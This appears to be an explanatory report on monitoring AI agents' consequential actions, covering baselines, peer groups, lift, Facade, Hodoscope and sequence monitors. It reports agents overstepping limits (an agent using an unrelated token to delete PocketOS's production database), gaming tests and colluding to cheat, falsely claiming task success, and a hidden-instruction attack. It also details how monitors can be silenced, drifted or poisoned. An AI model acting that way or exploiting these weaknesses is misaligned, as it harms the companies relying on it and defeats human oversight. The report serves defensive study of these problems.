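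Agents that share faults may also fail at the same time. An average of one wrong transfer every 50 months could mean ten on a single day and then none for decades. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A long period without failures is therefore less reassuring than it would be with 50 unrelated employees.

### Monitors that run on a clock

Agents also work at a different pace from the people and processes that many monitors were tuned for. Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each sign of trouble and fades over time. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) tested a monitor whose score falls halfway back to its resting level every 150 seconds. Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs through it, changing only the time between actions.

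The agent did exactly the same things in each run. When its actions were a second apart or less, the score reached the alarm level in every run and stayed there. When they were 60 seconds apart, the score reached that level in only one run, and at 150 seconds or more it never did. A score with this half-life loses only 0.7% of its excess in a second and a half, so signs of trouble accumulate. It loses 24% in a minute, and in these runs new signs usually arrived too slowly to make up for that loss.

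Modgil also timed an agent running on a small, fast model and found a median gap of 1.53 seconds between actions, well within the range where the alarm stays on. A later correction narrowed that finding because agents with larger models in a production system acted more slowly, and in their shorter sessions the monitor collected too little evidence to stay at its maximum. How such a monitor fails depends on the agent's speed and the length of the session.

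The delay before a consequential action may leave the monitor least sensitive just as the action happens. If the company holds a transfer for ten minutes while a person considers it, the score loses 94% of its excess by the time the transfer goes out. Modgil expects approval waits to silence monitors of this kind, but did not measure any.

Counting by action instead of by second avoids the problem. Modgil tried a standard method called CUSUM, which adds to a score for each error and subtracts a fixed amount for each action. It raised the same alarms at every speed. Raising an alarm only when the score first crosses the threshold reduced the alarms to three or fewer per run. But the one run with human labels gave no good evidence that such alarms come when people would want to step in.

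### Updates and rolling baselines

A record can also become less useful when the company switches its agents to a new model or gives them new instructions. The old and new actions may no longer be exchangeable, in which case the conformal p-value loses its guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach discuss handling changes in the mix of acceptable actions by giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble current ones. This can leave few useful cases in the part of the ranking that matters for an alarm.

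Such changes are frequent. The model that checks Claude Code's actions was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's March 2026 account and Claude Sonnet 5 in the tests that Yang and colleagues published in November. If the company had to restart its record every four months, the record would never contain more than 80 transfers, 240 credential uses or 480 deployments. The smallest possible p-values would be 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.2% respectively, so an alarm set at 0.1% could never fire for any of the three.

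Some of the record should still be useful after a model update. The usual payees and invoice sizes depend mostly on the company's business, while the order of an agent's tool calls and the number of times it retries a command depend on the model. The company can keep the business data and start collecting the rest again.

Standard guidance for cloud customers assumes much more frequent behavior. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent to build a baseline, including how often it uses each tool and how often it passes work to a person. It then recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It also recommends comparing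 anomalies with the dates of model updates.

This is sensible advice for ordinary tool calls, since the company's average agent makes 4,000 of them a month. But most of the agents would make no large transfers in four weeks. Even across the whole company, a one-week window would contain only about five transfers, so the p-value could not be lower than 17%.

Frequent updates can also train a detector to accept bad behavior. Axelsson lists this as a weakness of anomaly detection, because an attacker can gradually make illegitimate activity look normal. An overeager agent could have the same effect without an attacker if it exceeded its instructions a little more each week and nobody objected.

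AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline for each agent, because a threshold that suits a coding agent may cause false alarms or missed detections for another kind of agent. For large transfers, an average agent would take about 208 years to produce the 999 cases needed for an alarm at 0.1%. The company can follow the advice for an agent's everyday tool calls, but a baseline for large transfers would have to pool cases from similar agents or people.

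## Comparing the action with what similar agents and people do

Banks also lack a payment history when someone opens an account, but they still have to decide whether the first large payment looks right. Bolton and Hand point out that a bank can base its expectations on similar accounts instead of the account's own past. For example, people with their first credit card usually spend cautiously at first, while people who have transferred a debt from another card do not. A first-time cardholder who quickly makes many purchases therefore looks suspicious.

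When an agent has made only three large transfers, or none, a company can compare the next one with the behavior of similar agents, people or accounts, called a peer group. The main difficulties are choosing the group and deciding how far to trust it.

### How banks borrow a history

Bolton and Hand described peer group analysis in 2001. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works for card accounts. For each account, the bank finds other accounts that have behaved similarly. It assumes that the group will keep behaving similarly, and it flags an account that later departs strongly from the rest.

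Suppose an agent that pays invoices usually sends $40,000 a week, then sends $90,000 in the last week of a quarter. That looks alarming compared with its own history, but if its peers averaged $85,000 that week, with a standard deviation of $10,000, the agent was only half a standard deviation above them. If the peers had stayed at $40,000 with the same spread, it would have been five standard deviations above. Comparing with peers would also flag an agent that kept paying $40,000 while its peers doubled their payments, which a check against its own history would miss.

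This method picks peers by their past behavior, so it needs some history. *BankSealer*, by Carminati, Caron and colleagues, describes a system for ranking suspicious online payments that had to handle customers with almost no history. A leading Italian bank put a version of it into use. The data covered nine months and 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers, an average of about eight each, and many customers had made too few to build a profile from.

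For an established customer, BankSealer counts how often each payee, destination country, range of amounts and other feature value has appeared in past payments. A new payment scores log(1/frequency) on each feature, so rare values add more to the total. BankSealer then multiplies the total by the payment amount and ranks payments for analysts to review by the result.

When a customer has made only about three payments, BankSealer also scores a new payment against the histories of the most similar customers. It finds them using six simple figures, such as the average amount, the time between payments and the number of payments abroad. For a customer with no history, it treats every customer of the bank as a peer.

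A first payment to a payee has a frequency of zero, which would make the score infinite. BankSealer therefore replaces the zero with 0.01/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the peers' payments that have the new value. This works reasonably well for destination countries. A country that receives 90% of the peers' payments gets a frequency of 0.1 and adds 2.3 to the score, while a country that nobody pays gets 0.01 and adds 4.6. It helps much less with payees, because an electricity company that receives 2% of the peers' payments adds 4.59 and an account that nobody has ever paid adds 4.61.

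Carminati and colleagues tested the system by adding artificial frauds to real transfers, so that the frauds made up 1% of the total. They counted a fraud as found if the system ranked it in the top 1%.

| Planted fraud | Established customers | Customers with few transfers | New customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief connects from abroad and pays a foreign account | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Thief connects from inside the country and pays a domestic account | 84% | 93% | 42% |
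| Malware redirects the customer's own transfer to a domestic account | 17% | 61% | 3% |

The whole bank was a poor peer group for new customers. Comparing against it exposed transfers that would be odd for almost anyone, but BankSealer found only 3% of redirected domestic payments, which look like thousands of legitimate ones. Carminati and colleagues say the figures in the middle column are high because these customers had so few past transactions that even a fraud designed to look legitimate can seem very different. Presumably many of their honest payments looked different too, so the figures are less impressive than they seem.

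### Weighing an agent's record against its peers

When an agent has taken only a few similar actions, a monitor should compare the next one with both the agent's own record and its peers' records. Three large transfers, for example, are far too few to estimate how often an agent sends money to new payees. If two of the three went to new payees, the agent's record alone would put the rate at 67%, and another large transfer to a new payee would look normal.

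The company can combine the two sources by treating the peers' rate as if it were a certain number of extra cases. If *x* of the agent's *n* transfers went to new payees, the peers' rate is *p*, and the peers count as *m* cases, the pooled estimate is

(*x* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*)

If an agent has sent two of its three transfers to new payees, its peers send 10% of theirs to new payees (a figure the Good-Turing estimate could supply), and the peers' record is weighted as 20 cases, the pooled estimate is (2 + 2)/(3 + 20), or 17%. An agent with no new payees in three transfers gets an estimate of 9% instead of 0%, so its first new payee doesn't look impossible.

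The choice of 20 matters a lot, and it should depend on how much the agents really differ from each other. If *s* is the standard deviation of their true rates, a standard choice is

*m* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*² − 1

A weight of 20 is about right when the agents' rates have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If the agents were more alike, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the peers would count as 99 cases and the estimate would fall to 12%. If they were very different, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the peers would count as only 3 cases and the estimate would be 38%. A company with sparse records can't measure *s* well, so it should try several values and see whether its alarms change.

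Pooling doesn't add information about the individual agent. If the peers' record has a weight of 20, the agent's own record counts for as much only after 20 large transfers, which takes more than four years at 0.4 a month. Until then, the estimate mostly describes the group, so an agent whose job is to sign up new suppliers will keep looking unusual when it does that work.

### Rare overall or rare for the task

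A log of 200,000 tool calls makes every large transfer look rare, whoever made it. Lift corrects for this. It measures how much more common an action is in a given context than overall:

lift = P(action | context) / P(action)

Suppose the company sorts a month's tool calls by the kind of task the agent was doing.

| Context | Tool calls | Large transfers | Share | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 200,000 | 20 | 0.01% | 1 |
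| Invoice tasks | 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% | 19 |
| Coding tasks | 150,000 | 1 | 0.0007% | 0.07 |
| Other tasks | 40,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Large transfers are 19 times as common on invoice tasks as they are overall, so 19 of the 20 look unremarkable. The other came from an agent assigned to write code. One case is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even if the true rate were five times higher, the lift would be only about 0.33. An alarm for low lift would have fired only on this transfer, the one that most warrants review, while an alarm for rare actions would have fired on all 20.

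The company has to leave the action it is judging out of the count. Otherwise, an action that has happened only once gets a lift of at least 1, whatever the context. If it happened on a coding task, its lift would be 1.33, because coding tasks account for 100% of the action's occurrences but only 75% of all calls. Leaving the action out leaves nothing to count, so simple counting doesn't work for first-time actions. The monitor needs some way to recognize that a new action resembles familiar ones.

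### How Facade learns lift

Facade, Google's system for detecting insider attacks, can make this comparison because it works from descriptions of employees and resources. A document's description lists its past readers and gives more weight to frequent ones. An employee's description covers job type, length of service and, above all, coworkers, meaning people who attend the same meetings, review the same code, report to the same manager or belong to the same cost center. Someone who has a different manager but the same manager's manager counts half as much as someone who has the same manager.

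Facade does not use the employee's identity to compute the score, so it can score a new hire's first week from that person's role and coworkers, without any personal history. If an employee transfers to another department, Facade accounts for the move the next day, when it refreshes its data on coworkers, and the model does not need retraining.

Facade's neural networks turn the two descriptions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a larger distance between the embeddings means a higher anomaly score. Google makes the artificial anomalies for training by shuffling the employees and resources in ordinary pairs.

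Suppose Alice in finance opened a budget and Bob in engineering opened a design document. Training pairs each person's context with the document they opened and labels both pairs as ordinary. It then swaps the documents and labels the new pairs as anomalies. Facade's designers used ten such mismatches for each real access. Some mismatches are harmless, because two members of the same team could easily open each other's files. Google's researchers worked out what score the training produces and proved that, with enough data, these mislabeled pairs do no damage.

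Take one action *a* in one context *c*, and let *w* be its anomaly score. The pair turns up among real accesses with probability P(*a*,*c*). Among the mismatches it turns up with probability P(*a*)P(*c*), because shuffling draws the action and the context independently. Training penalizes a high score on a real pair and a low score on a mismatch. If ℓ is the penalty function and α is the weight on mismatches, this pair contributes

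P(*a*,*c*) ℓ(−*w*) + α P(*a*)P(*c*) ℓ(*w*)

The best score makes the derivative of this expression zero, which gives

α ℓ′(*w*) / ℓ′(−*w*) = P(*a*,*c*) / (P(*a*)P(*c*))

The right-hand side is the lift. The left-hand side falls as *w* rises, for any penalty that decreases smoothly, curves upward everywhere and flattens out. So the pair with the lower lift gets the higher anomaly score. With the logistic penalty, a common choice, the score is log α − log(lift). If α is 1, the company's invoice transfers would score −2.9 and the transfer from the coding task 2.7.

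An access raises the score only if it is rare for someone in the employee's position. Few people at a company open the board minutes, but they are the same people every time, so their accesses have high lift. Having an unusual job doesn't by itself attract suspicion.

The proof assumes a limited set of actions and contexts, unlimited data, and a model that can give every pair its own score. Facade uses a more complicated penalty and has to generalize between similar pairs, so its scores only approximate lift. But generalizing also lets it score pairs that have never occurred, which counting cannot do.

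### Fifteen volunteers

Google tested Facade by having fifteen employees, most of them software engineers, spend two weeks trying to reach sensitive information outside their normal work, on topics such as an unreleased device or current AI research. They used their ordinary logins and chose their own methods. Investigators later identified 980 events from these simulated attacks in logs covering more than 100,000 staff.

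The best-known number from this test, a false positive rate of 0.0003%, is for the attack event that Facade ranked highest. An analyst who read only the top 3 events in every million would have found that one and missed at least 976 of the 980. Reading the top 1 in 100,000 found four events, all about the unreleased device. Reading the top 1 in 10,000 found attacks on three of the four topics, but at Google's scale analysts would have to read thousands of events a day.

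Missing most of the events matters less than it seems, because finding one would start an investigation that could uncover the others. Many of the missed events were also harmless on their own, such as looking up a colleague in the staff directory.

Google's Facade system therefore ranks people instead of events. It gathers a week of each person's actions, groups similar ones, and adds up the highest score in each group, so a page that triggers a hundred near-identical requests counts about once. With ten audits a day, this method found three or four of the 15 volunteers. Simpler methods, such as adding up all of a person's scores, needed many times more audits to do as well.

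Catching three or four of 15 attackers means missing 73% to 80% of them, and the miss rate would be higher if analysts sometimes audited an attacker without recognizing the attack. The result is still good for a company of that size, because ten people picked at random each day would almost never include an attacker. But Google calls Facade a last line of defense, and a company couldn't responsibly use a monitor with this miss rate as the only check on large transfers.

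### Where the method runs out

Facade describes a resource by the people who have opened it before, so it drops the first access to any resource. For transfers, the equivalent is a payment to a payee that nobody at the company has paid before. If 37.5% of the company's transfers went to new payees, as in the earlier example, a monitor designed this way would skip all of those transfers, and a payment to a thief's account would very likely be one of them.

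Facade also can't detect misuse within someone's normal work. For example, it can't distinguish an employee who steals files from their own project from one who is working on it. Google relies on other defenses for such cases. The problem is worse for agents, since their most common serious failure is acting on the wrong target. If an invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment is still a large transfer on an invoice task, so it has the same lift of 19 as every other such transfer.

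Facade needs a stable identifier for each resource to look up who has used it, and it did better with documents and database tables than with requests to internal services. Its designers consider commands that people type by hand an open problem, and much of a coding agent's work consists of such commands.

Finally, Facade relies on data about human coworkers. Google first described it in 2024, and the current version of the paper, from 2025 or later, states that the method does not apply to service accounts or AI agents because they attend no meetings and have no manager. Its designers think training on mismatches could be adapted to agents, but they leave open how to describe an agent.

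### What an agent has instead of coworkers

The record of consequential actions already contains some candidates: the task, the person who requested it, the tools the agent can use and the model version.

The task is probably the most useful basis for grouping runs to compare. In Bühler and colleagues' experiment, runs of the same task were about twice as similar as sets that included a very different task. The weakness is that someone other than the agent has to label the task, because an agent that has drifted from its instructions may write a description that has drifted too.

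Comparing actions by requester is attractive because people have coworkers. If the finance manager asks an agent to pay a supplier, the monitor can compare the payment with those that other finance staff have requested. In principle, the monitor could reuse Facade's whole description of an employee for the person behind the agent. This would work badly for agents that start on a schedule or act for a shared inbox.

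Grouping agents by tools or model version alone makes for a weaker comparison. Two agents with the same access to the bank could have quite different jobs, and the model version has little to do with whom the company pays.

*TraceAegis* groups runs that have the same sequence of tool calls and derives a rule from each group that connects earlier inputs with the main action. In a medical example, an agent records a symptom and then suggests a specialist, and a knee problem leads to an orthopedist. A run that recorded a knee problem and suggested a heart specialist would have the right sequence but would break the rule. For an invoice agent, the equivalent rule is that the payee must match the supplier on the invoice the agent has just read. This test is much more precise than comparing amounts and could catch a payment to the wrong supplier, which lift cannot. However, a run with a new sequence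 has no peer group, so there is no rule to check it against.

A company can also compare agents with the people who did the job before them. If staff made 20 large transfers a month for five years, the company has 1,200 human cases, more than the 999 required for an alarm with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. These cases show which suppliers the company pays, how much and at what time of the month. They reveal little about an agent's speed or typical mistakes, and the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the agent's transfers and the earlier human ones are interchangeable. The company should therefore use the human record to check business details such as the supplier and amount, and leave out features such as the time of day.

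Using every attribute at once can make the comparison groups too small. Five kinds of task, four departments and two model versions make 40 groups, so a year's 240 large transfers would average six per group. Compared with only six others, a new transfer could never look more unusual than 1 in 7. The pooled estimate can help because it supplements a small group's data with data from a larger one, such as all invoice tasks in any department, which can in turn be supplemented with data from the whole company.

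### Comparing whole groups of agents

A company may also want to know whether one group of agents has picked up a habit that the others lack. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for this, released in April. The tool doesn't need a list of bad behaviors. It looks for actions that are much more common in one group than in the rest, and a person then decides whether they are a problem.

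An AI model first summarizes each tool call in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason, without names of files or projects. Two agents that search for a function in different programs should then get nearly the same summary. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, and the tool places the embeddings on a flat map where similar actions lie close together. For each group *g*, it estimates how densely the group's actions cover each point *p* of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

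Δ(*p*) = *f*<sub>*g*</sub>(*p*) − average of *f*(*p*) over the other groups

A reviewer starts with the areas of the map where the difference is largest. The tool can also suggest a reading order that favors these areas but spreads across the map, so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading the same thing.

Zhong and colleagues used it to compare AI models on Commit0, a test in which an agent has to rewrite code that the testers have removed from a project. In one cluster of actions, which was far more common with MiniMax-M2.5, the agent found the original code in the project's saved history and copied it. After the testers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

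On three sets of agent runs, a reviewer who followed the tool's order would have found the first confirmed misbehavior within four actions on average. Reading in random order would have taken 6 to 23 times as long. In one set, 79 of the 4,006 actions were misbehavior, and the company's average agent takes about 4,000 actions in a month.

The tool can find things that an AI judge misses. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading a project's history in this way, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report that described the trick. They then added examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of several AI monitors. This helped the weaker monitors, but a stronger one's detection rate fell from 86% to 58% at a false positive rate of 5%. They suspect that the examples narrowed what it looked for. A company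 that collects examples of bad behavior should test how they affect its monitor before adding them to the instructions.

A more basic limitation of Hodoscope for consequential actions is that it subtracts one group's density from another's, whereas lift divides them. A habit that makes up 2% of one group's actions and none of the other's produces a large difference, but the one large transfer among 150,000 coding calls produces practically none, although its lift is very low. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behavior from a single run may not form a visible cluster, that the tool needs a comparison group, and that it loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often. The company could use Hodoscope on ordinary tool calls, for instance to compare agents before and after a model update, and keep lift for the actions on its list.

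### Moving a detector from employees to agents

A company that already monitors its employees might want to use the same detector on its agents. Rimal tested this in a single-author preprint by converting employee logs and agents' records into a common format and running three kinds of detector across five domains. One was an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. After training on 329,000 days of employee activity, it kept 97% of its detection power on agents' records. On benchmarks of agents' tool calls, it did slightly better than detectors trained on that kind of data, reaching 104.8% of their detection power.

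These percentages are relative to another result, so a high one doesn't show that a detector is good. A detector that ranks a bad record above a good one 60% of the time is barely better than chance, but it could fall to 58% on agents and still keep 97% of its score. A figure above 100% might also mean that the detector trained on agents was weak.

Rimal's experiments show that synthetic data can be misleading. On synthetic records, tool misuse looked almost impossible to detect, with a bad record ranked above a good one about 52% of the time, close to chance. On 500 records from a benchmark of agent runs, the figure was 81% to 94%. Rimal attributes the low result to circular reasoning in how the synthetic records were made. Rimal also concludes that a detector's biases and blind spots carry over to agents along with its abilities. This is to be expected, since a detector that cannot spot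 an employee misusing files from their own project has no obvious way to spot an agent doing the same.

Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, are more pessimistic about moving detectors, though they discuss moving them between companies, not from people to agents. They argue that every organization has its own roles, workflows and idea of acceptable behavior, so a model trained on one company's users rarely works directly at another. This is their judgment about the field, and they did not test it in a new experiment. The two views are compatible if general signs of trouble, such as a burst of activity, carry over between settings but the local meaning of an action does not. Judging a large transfer depends almost entirely on that local meaning, because a detector trained elsewhere has no data on which suppliers the company normally pays.

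Google has published Facade's code but not its trained model, partly because the model would reveal confidential facts about the company. Others would have to train it on their own records. Google trained it on billions of accesses, while the 50-agent company produces 2.4 million tool calls a year. With that little data, a table of counts with some pooling may work as well as Facade, and a reviewer can check the arithmetic.

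### When the peers share the fault

All these methods treat the group as a guide to acceptable behavior, which can fail when most of the group misbehaves. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 1,260 agents coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so that an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The agents worked in teams of three with a shared chat. In teams where nobody prompted the agents either way, 62.9% of them cheated. A monitor that compared each agent with its peers would have rated honest agents as slightly more unusual than those that cheated.

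A teammate's messages also influenced the agents. Each team had a fourth member that the researchers controlled. When it announced in the chat that it had cheated and that everyone did so, 66.2% of the agents cheated. When it reported that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, 55.7% did. The effect on some models was larger than the difference between these averages, because other models behaved the same way whatever they read. Among the agents that cheated, 3.4% described cheating as normal when the teammate was silent, compared with 13.7% when it said it had cheated.

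Agents that can exchange messages may change their habits together, and comparing them with one another would not reveal the change. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a large-scale example, the Hugging Face incident, in which agents from separate, supposedly isolated environments worked together on cheating for days.

A company can guard against shared faults by comparing the agent with some peers that are unlikely to have the same fault, such as agents on a different developer's model, agents without access to the same messages, or the staff who used to do the job. If agents on one model all start doing something that none of these peers do, the company can see the difference. This doesn't help if the fault is in the task itself, such as an invoice template with the wrong account number, which would mislead every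 agent and most people.

### Records that mislead

A borrowed history can also contain wrong actions that nobody noticed. Google tested Facade's tolerance for such errors by copying the volunteers' attacks into the training data and labeling them as ordinary work. With up to four copies of each attack event, analysts could still find some attacks by reading the top-ranked 1 in 100,000 events. With up to 16 copies, they had to read the top 1 in 10,000. With 256 or more, Facade did worse than picking events at random.

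At 256 copies, the attacks made up only about 0.0025% of the training data. Facade tolerated random errors far better, and still found some attacks when just under 1% of the supposedly ordinary records were wrong. This is because random errors are spread over millions of combinations of people and files and barely change the lift of any one of them, while copies of the same attack all raise the lift of the same few combinations.

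At a small company, far fewer repetitions would be enough. Suppose a faulty instruction leads coding agents to make 20 large transfers in a month instead of one, and nobody objects. The month's total rises to 39, and the lift of a large transfer on a coding task rises from 0.07 to 0.68. Another such transfer would hardly stand out. Before it uses a record as a baseline, the company should therefore look for repeated actions that nobody has checked.

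A record can mislead even if every action in it is acceptable. The Federal Reserve (2019) describes a fraud that uses a synthetic identity, which combines real information, such as a valid Social Security number, with an invented name or address. The fraudster builds up a good credit record under this identity, then "busts out" by buying expensive goods on credit and disappearing. The fraudster may keep several accounts in good standing by paying in full and on time, which typically leads lenders to raise the credit limits (Federal Reserve, *Payment Default Scheme*). In one example, the fraudster first pays off the whole balance on a $15,000 credit line every month (Federal Reserve, *How Fraudsters Increase Their Payouts*).

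Neither the account's own history nor its peer group helps here, because until the final purchases the account behaves like a reliable customer's and its peers are reliable customers. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) warns that traditional fraud models may not flag such accounts. The good record also leads the lender to extend more credit, which makes the theft larger.

An agent's record can mislead in the same way even if the agent has no such plan. The agent may pay small invoices correctly for a year and then encounter its first foreign-currency invoice, hidden instruction or model update. By the rule of three, 240 correct payments show that its error rate on similar payments is probably below 1.25%. They are much weaker evidence about larger payments, which may come from different suppliers and follow different rules. If the company raises the agent's limit from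 $15,000 to $150,000 because of the clean year, it can lose ten times as much on a single transfer, and the agent's record contains no transfers above $15,000.

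## Watching the steps that lead up to the action

An agent that has never sent more than $15,000 still has a history of the steps it takes before paying. It opens the invoice, finds the supplier's record, compares the amount with the purchase order and sends the payment instruction. At the hypothetical company, agents make 20 large transfers a month but 10,000 tool calls on invoice tasks. An alarm at 0.1% needs 999 past cases, which would take about four years to collect from large transfers but only three days from tool calls.

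A monitor can therefore learn which steps usually come before a consequential action, even if the action itself has no baseline. This is useful only if wrong actions tend to follow unusual steps, which they sometimes do.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single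 command. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on that volume.

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway, the provider, later recovered the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). It also changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, as its website already did.

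In Anthropic's terms, this looks like an overeager action combined with an honest mistake. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and it apparently believed the deletion would affect only the test copy. The evidence for that belief is the agent's own explanation, written afterwards at Crane's request, which may not describe what produced the command. The agent's instructions already prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked.

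| Step | How common is it? | Could it have raised an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| A credential doesn't match in staging | Very | Not by itself |
| The agent plans to delete a volume nobody asked it to delete | Uncommon | Yes, if the agent wrote the plan down and a monitor read it |
| It searches unrelated files and finds a token | Reading files is common, but looking for credentials outside the task should not be | Yes, and this is probably the best place |
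| It uses the token to delete the volume | Rare | Only if the check ran before the command took effect |

Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, so using it for a deletion would also have stood out. But that mismatch appeared only in the deletion command itself. The agent's search for a token came earlier, but probably not early enough for a person to read an alert and respond, so the monitor would have had to pause the agent automatically.

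### Warning signs in people

Insider-threat researchers look for similar signs in employees. The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected cases of fraud, theft and sabotage by insiders for more than two decades. The critical-path model, which Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in 2015, arranges the signs in a rough sequence. Someone with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, comes under stress from a demotion or a debt. The person's behavior then becomes worrying, and the employer ignores it or handles it badly.

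An obstacle such as the mismatched credential can act on an agent much as stress over debts or grudges acts on a person. Searching for somebody else's token is worrying behavior, and the organization adds to the risk by allowing a token far more power than its job requires.

Research that starts from known culprits can show how many of them gave warning signs, but not how many innocent colleagues gave the same signs. This is a serious weakness if the research is used to set alarms. Insiders who do serious harm are so rare that even if only 5% of innocent employees showed a sign, nearly everyone who showed it would be innocent. An employer could do a lot of damage by treating them all as suspects.

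Agents are easier to study because their logs also cover the runs that ended well. A company can count how often an agent looks for a credential outside its task and then does nothing wrong with it. It can also correct the searching, since an agent shouldn't look for such credentials whether or not harm follows. Each case a person reviews gives the company a labeled example, which it would almost never get from large transfers.

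How much a sign should raise suspicion depends on how much more often it comes before wrong actions than before acceptable ones:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | wrong) / P(sign | acceptable)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 uses of an administrator credential is wrong, and that the agent searches outside its task before half of the wrong uses and 1% of the acceptable ones. Seeing such a search multiplies the odds that the use is wrong by 50, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 4.8%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 71%.

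Signs are often not independent, though. An agent that goes looking for a token will nearly always use it for something new, so the second observation may add very little to the first. The company can estimate the 1% from its log, but not the half, because the log contains too few wrong uses.

### Learning the usual order of steps

The simplest baseline for a sequence records how often each kind of step follows another. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues built such records from twelve public collections of agent runs in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026). They sorted the steps into kinds, such as "search" or "edit", and drew finite-state machines, which are maps with one state for each kind of step and one for the start. The maps had only 7 to 43 states, so there was plenty of data for each state.

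If step *a* has followed state *q* in *C*(*q*,*a*) past cases, and there are *K* kinds of step, the estimated probability that it comes next is

P(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*,*a*) + 1) / (total steps seen after *q* + *K*)

The surprise of a step is −log₂ of this probability. Suppose the company's agents meet 2,000 access errors a month and can take 20 kinds of step. If they retry after 1,200 of those errors, a retry has a surprise of about 0.75 bits. If they open a credentials file after 8 of them, that step has a surprise of 7.8 bits. A step that has never followed an access error has a surprise of 11 bits, not infinity, because the formula adds one to every count.

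This would suit the PocketOS sequence if the company categorized the steps well. A map that recorded the deletion only as "ran a web command" would have treated it much like a harmless request. The basic version also uses only the latest step, so the access error no longer counts once the agent does something else.

Cho and colleagues used surprise scores and other features of the runs to train a classifier on labeled outcomes. Most of its tests involved failed tasks, such as unsolved programming problems, but one collection, ATBench, has labels for safe and unsafe runs. On ATBench, the classifier ranked an unsafe run above a safe one 89% of the time. This is some evidence that harmful runs differ from safe ones in the order of their steps, although a company with no labeled failures couldn't train the same classifier on its own data.

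Their live monitor did much worse. On a set of coding runs, it caught 95.5% of failures after the agent had completed about a third of its work, and 85.9% of its alarms were right. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored slightly better on the combined measure the researchers used. These figures also imply that the monitor flagged roughly 84% of the successful runs.

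*TraceAegis* derives rules from groups of similar runs. Besides counting pairs of steps, it works out which tools depend on which others and which can be used in either order. It then splits each run into short units and checks whether each unit has appeared before. If so, it checks whether the details fit that unit's rule. A clinic agent can therefore visit orthopedics before psychiatry, instead of after, without setting off an alarm.

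*TraceAegis* tested this method on deliberately abnormal and malicious runs, not just failed tasks. It simulated a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs followed a new, malicious sequence, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with wrong details. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the method caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The same model without the learned rules caught 78% and 76%.

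The corresponding precision figures were 97% and 93%, but half the runs in these tests were abnormal. These figures imply false positive rates of about 3% and 7%. If only 1 clinic run in 1,000 were abnormal, precision would fall from 97% to about 3%.

A technology company also tried *TraceAegis* on one of its production agents, which looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's security testers created 140 runs with disrupted sequences, and the method caught 132. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking its findings, though no single step looked malicious.

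All these agents followed fairly fixed procedures. A coding agent often has good reason to work in a new order, so a rule that flags every unfamiliar sequence would probably flag much of its legitimate work. *TraceAegis* should therefore suit the company's invoice agents much better than its coding agents.

### Small signs that add up

A run can also go wrong gradually, with no single step that justifies an alarm. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this problem and tests it on an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. The agent attempted 361 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed runs, and it never used the option to report failure in about 9,100 calls to the model. An agent's own report is therefore a poor warning sign. In one failed run, the agent wrote "I've been going in circles"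 in its reasoning before it declared the task done.

At each step, CURA combines signals such as the amount of text the agent produces, phrases that suggest it is changing course, and unexpected changes on the screen. It adds them to a running total with CUSUM, the method Modgil used to count by action instead of by second:

*W*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *S*<sub>*t*</sub> − 0.5)

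Here *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the combined signal at step *t*. The effect of one odd step on the total soon fades, but a series of odd steps pushes the total over the alarm threshold.

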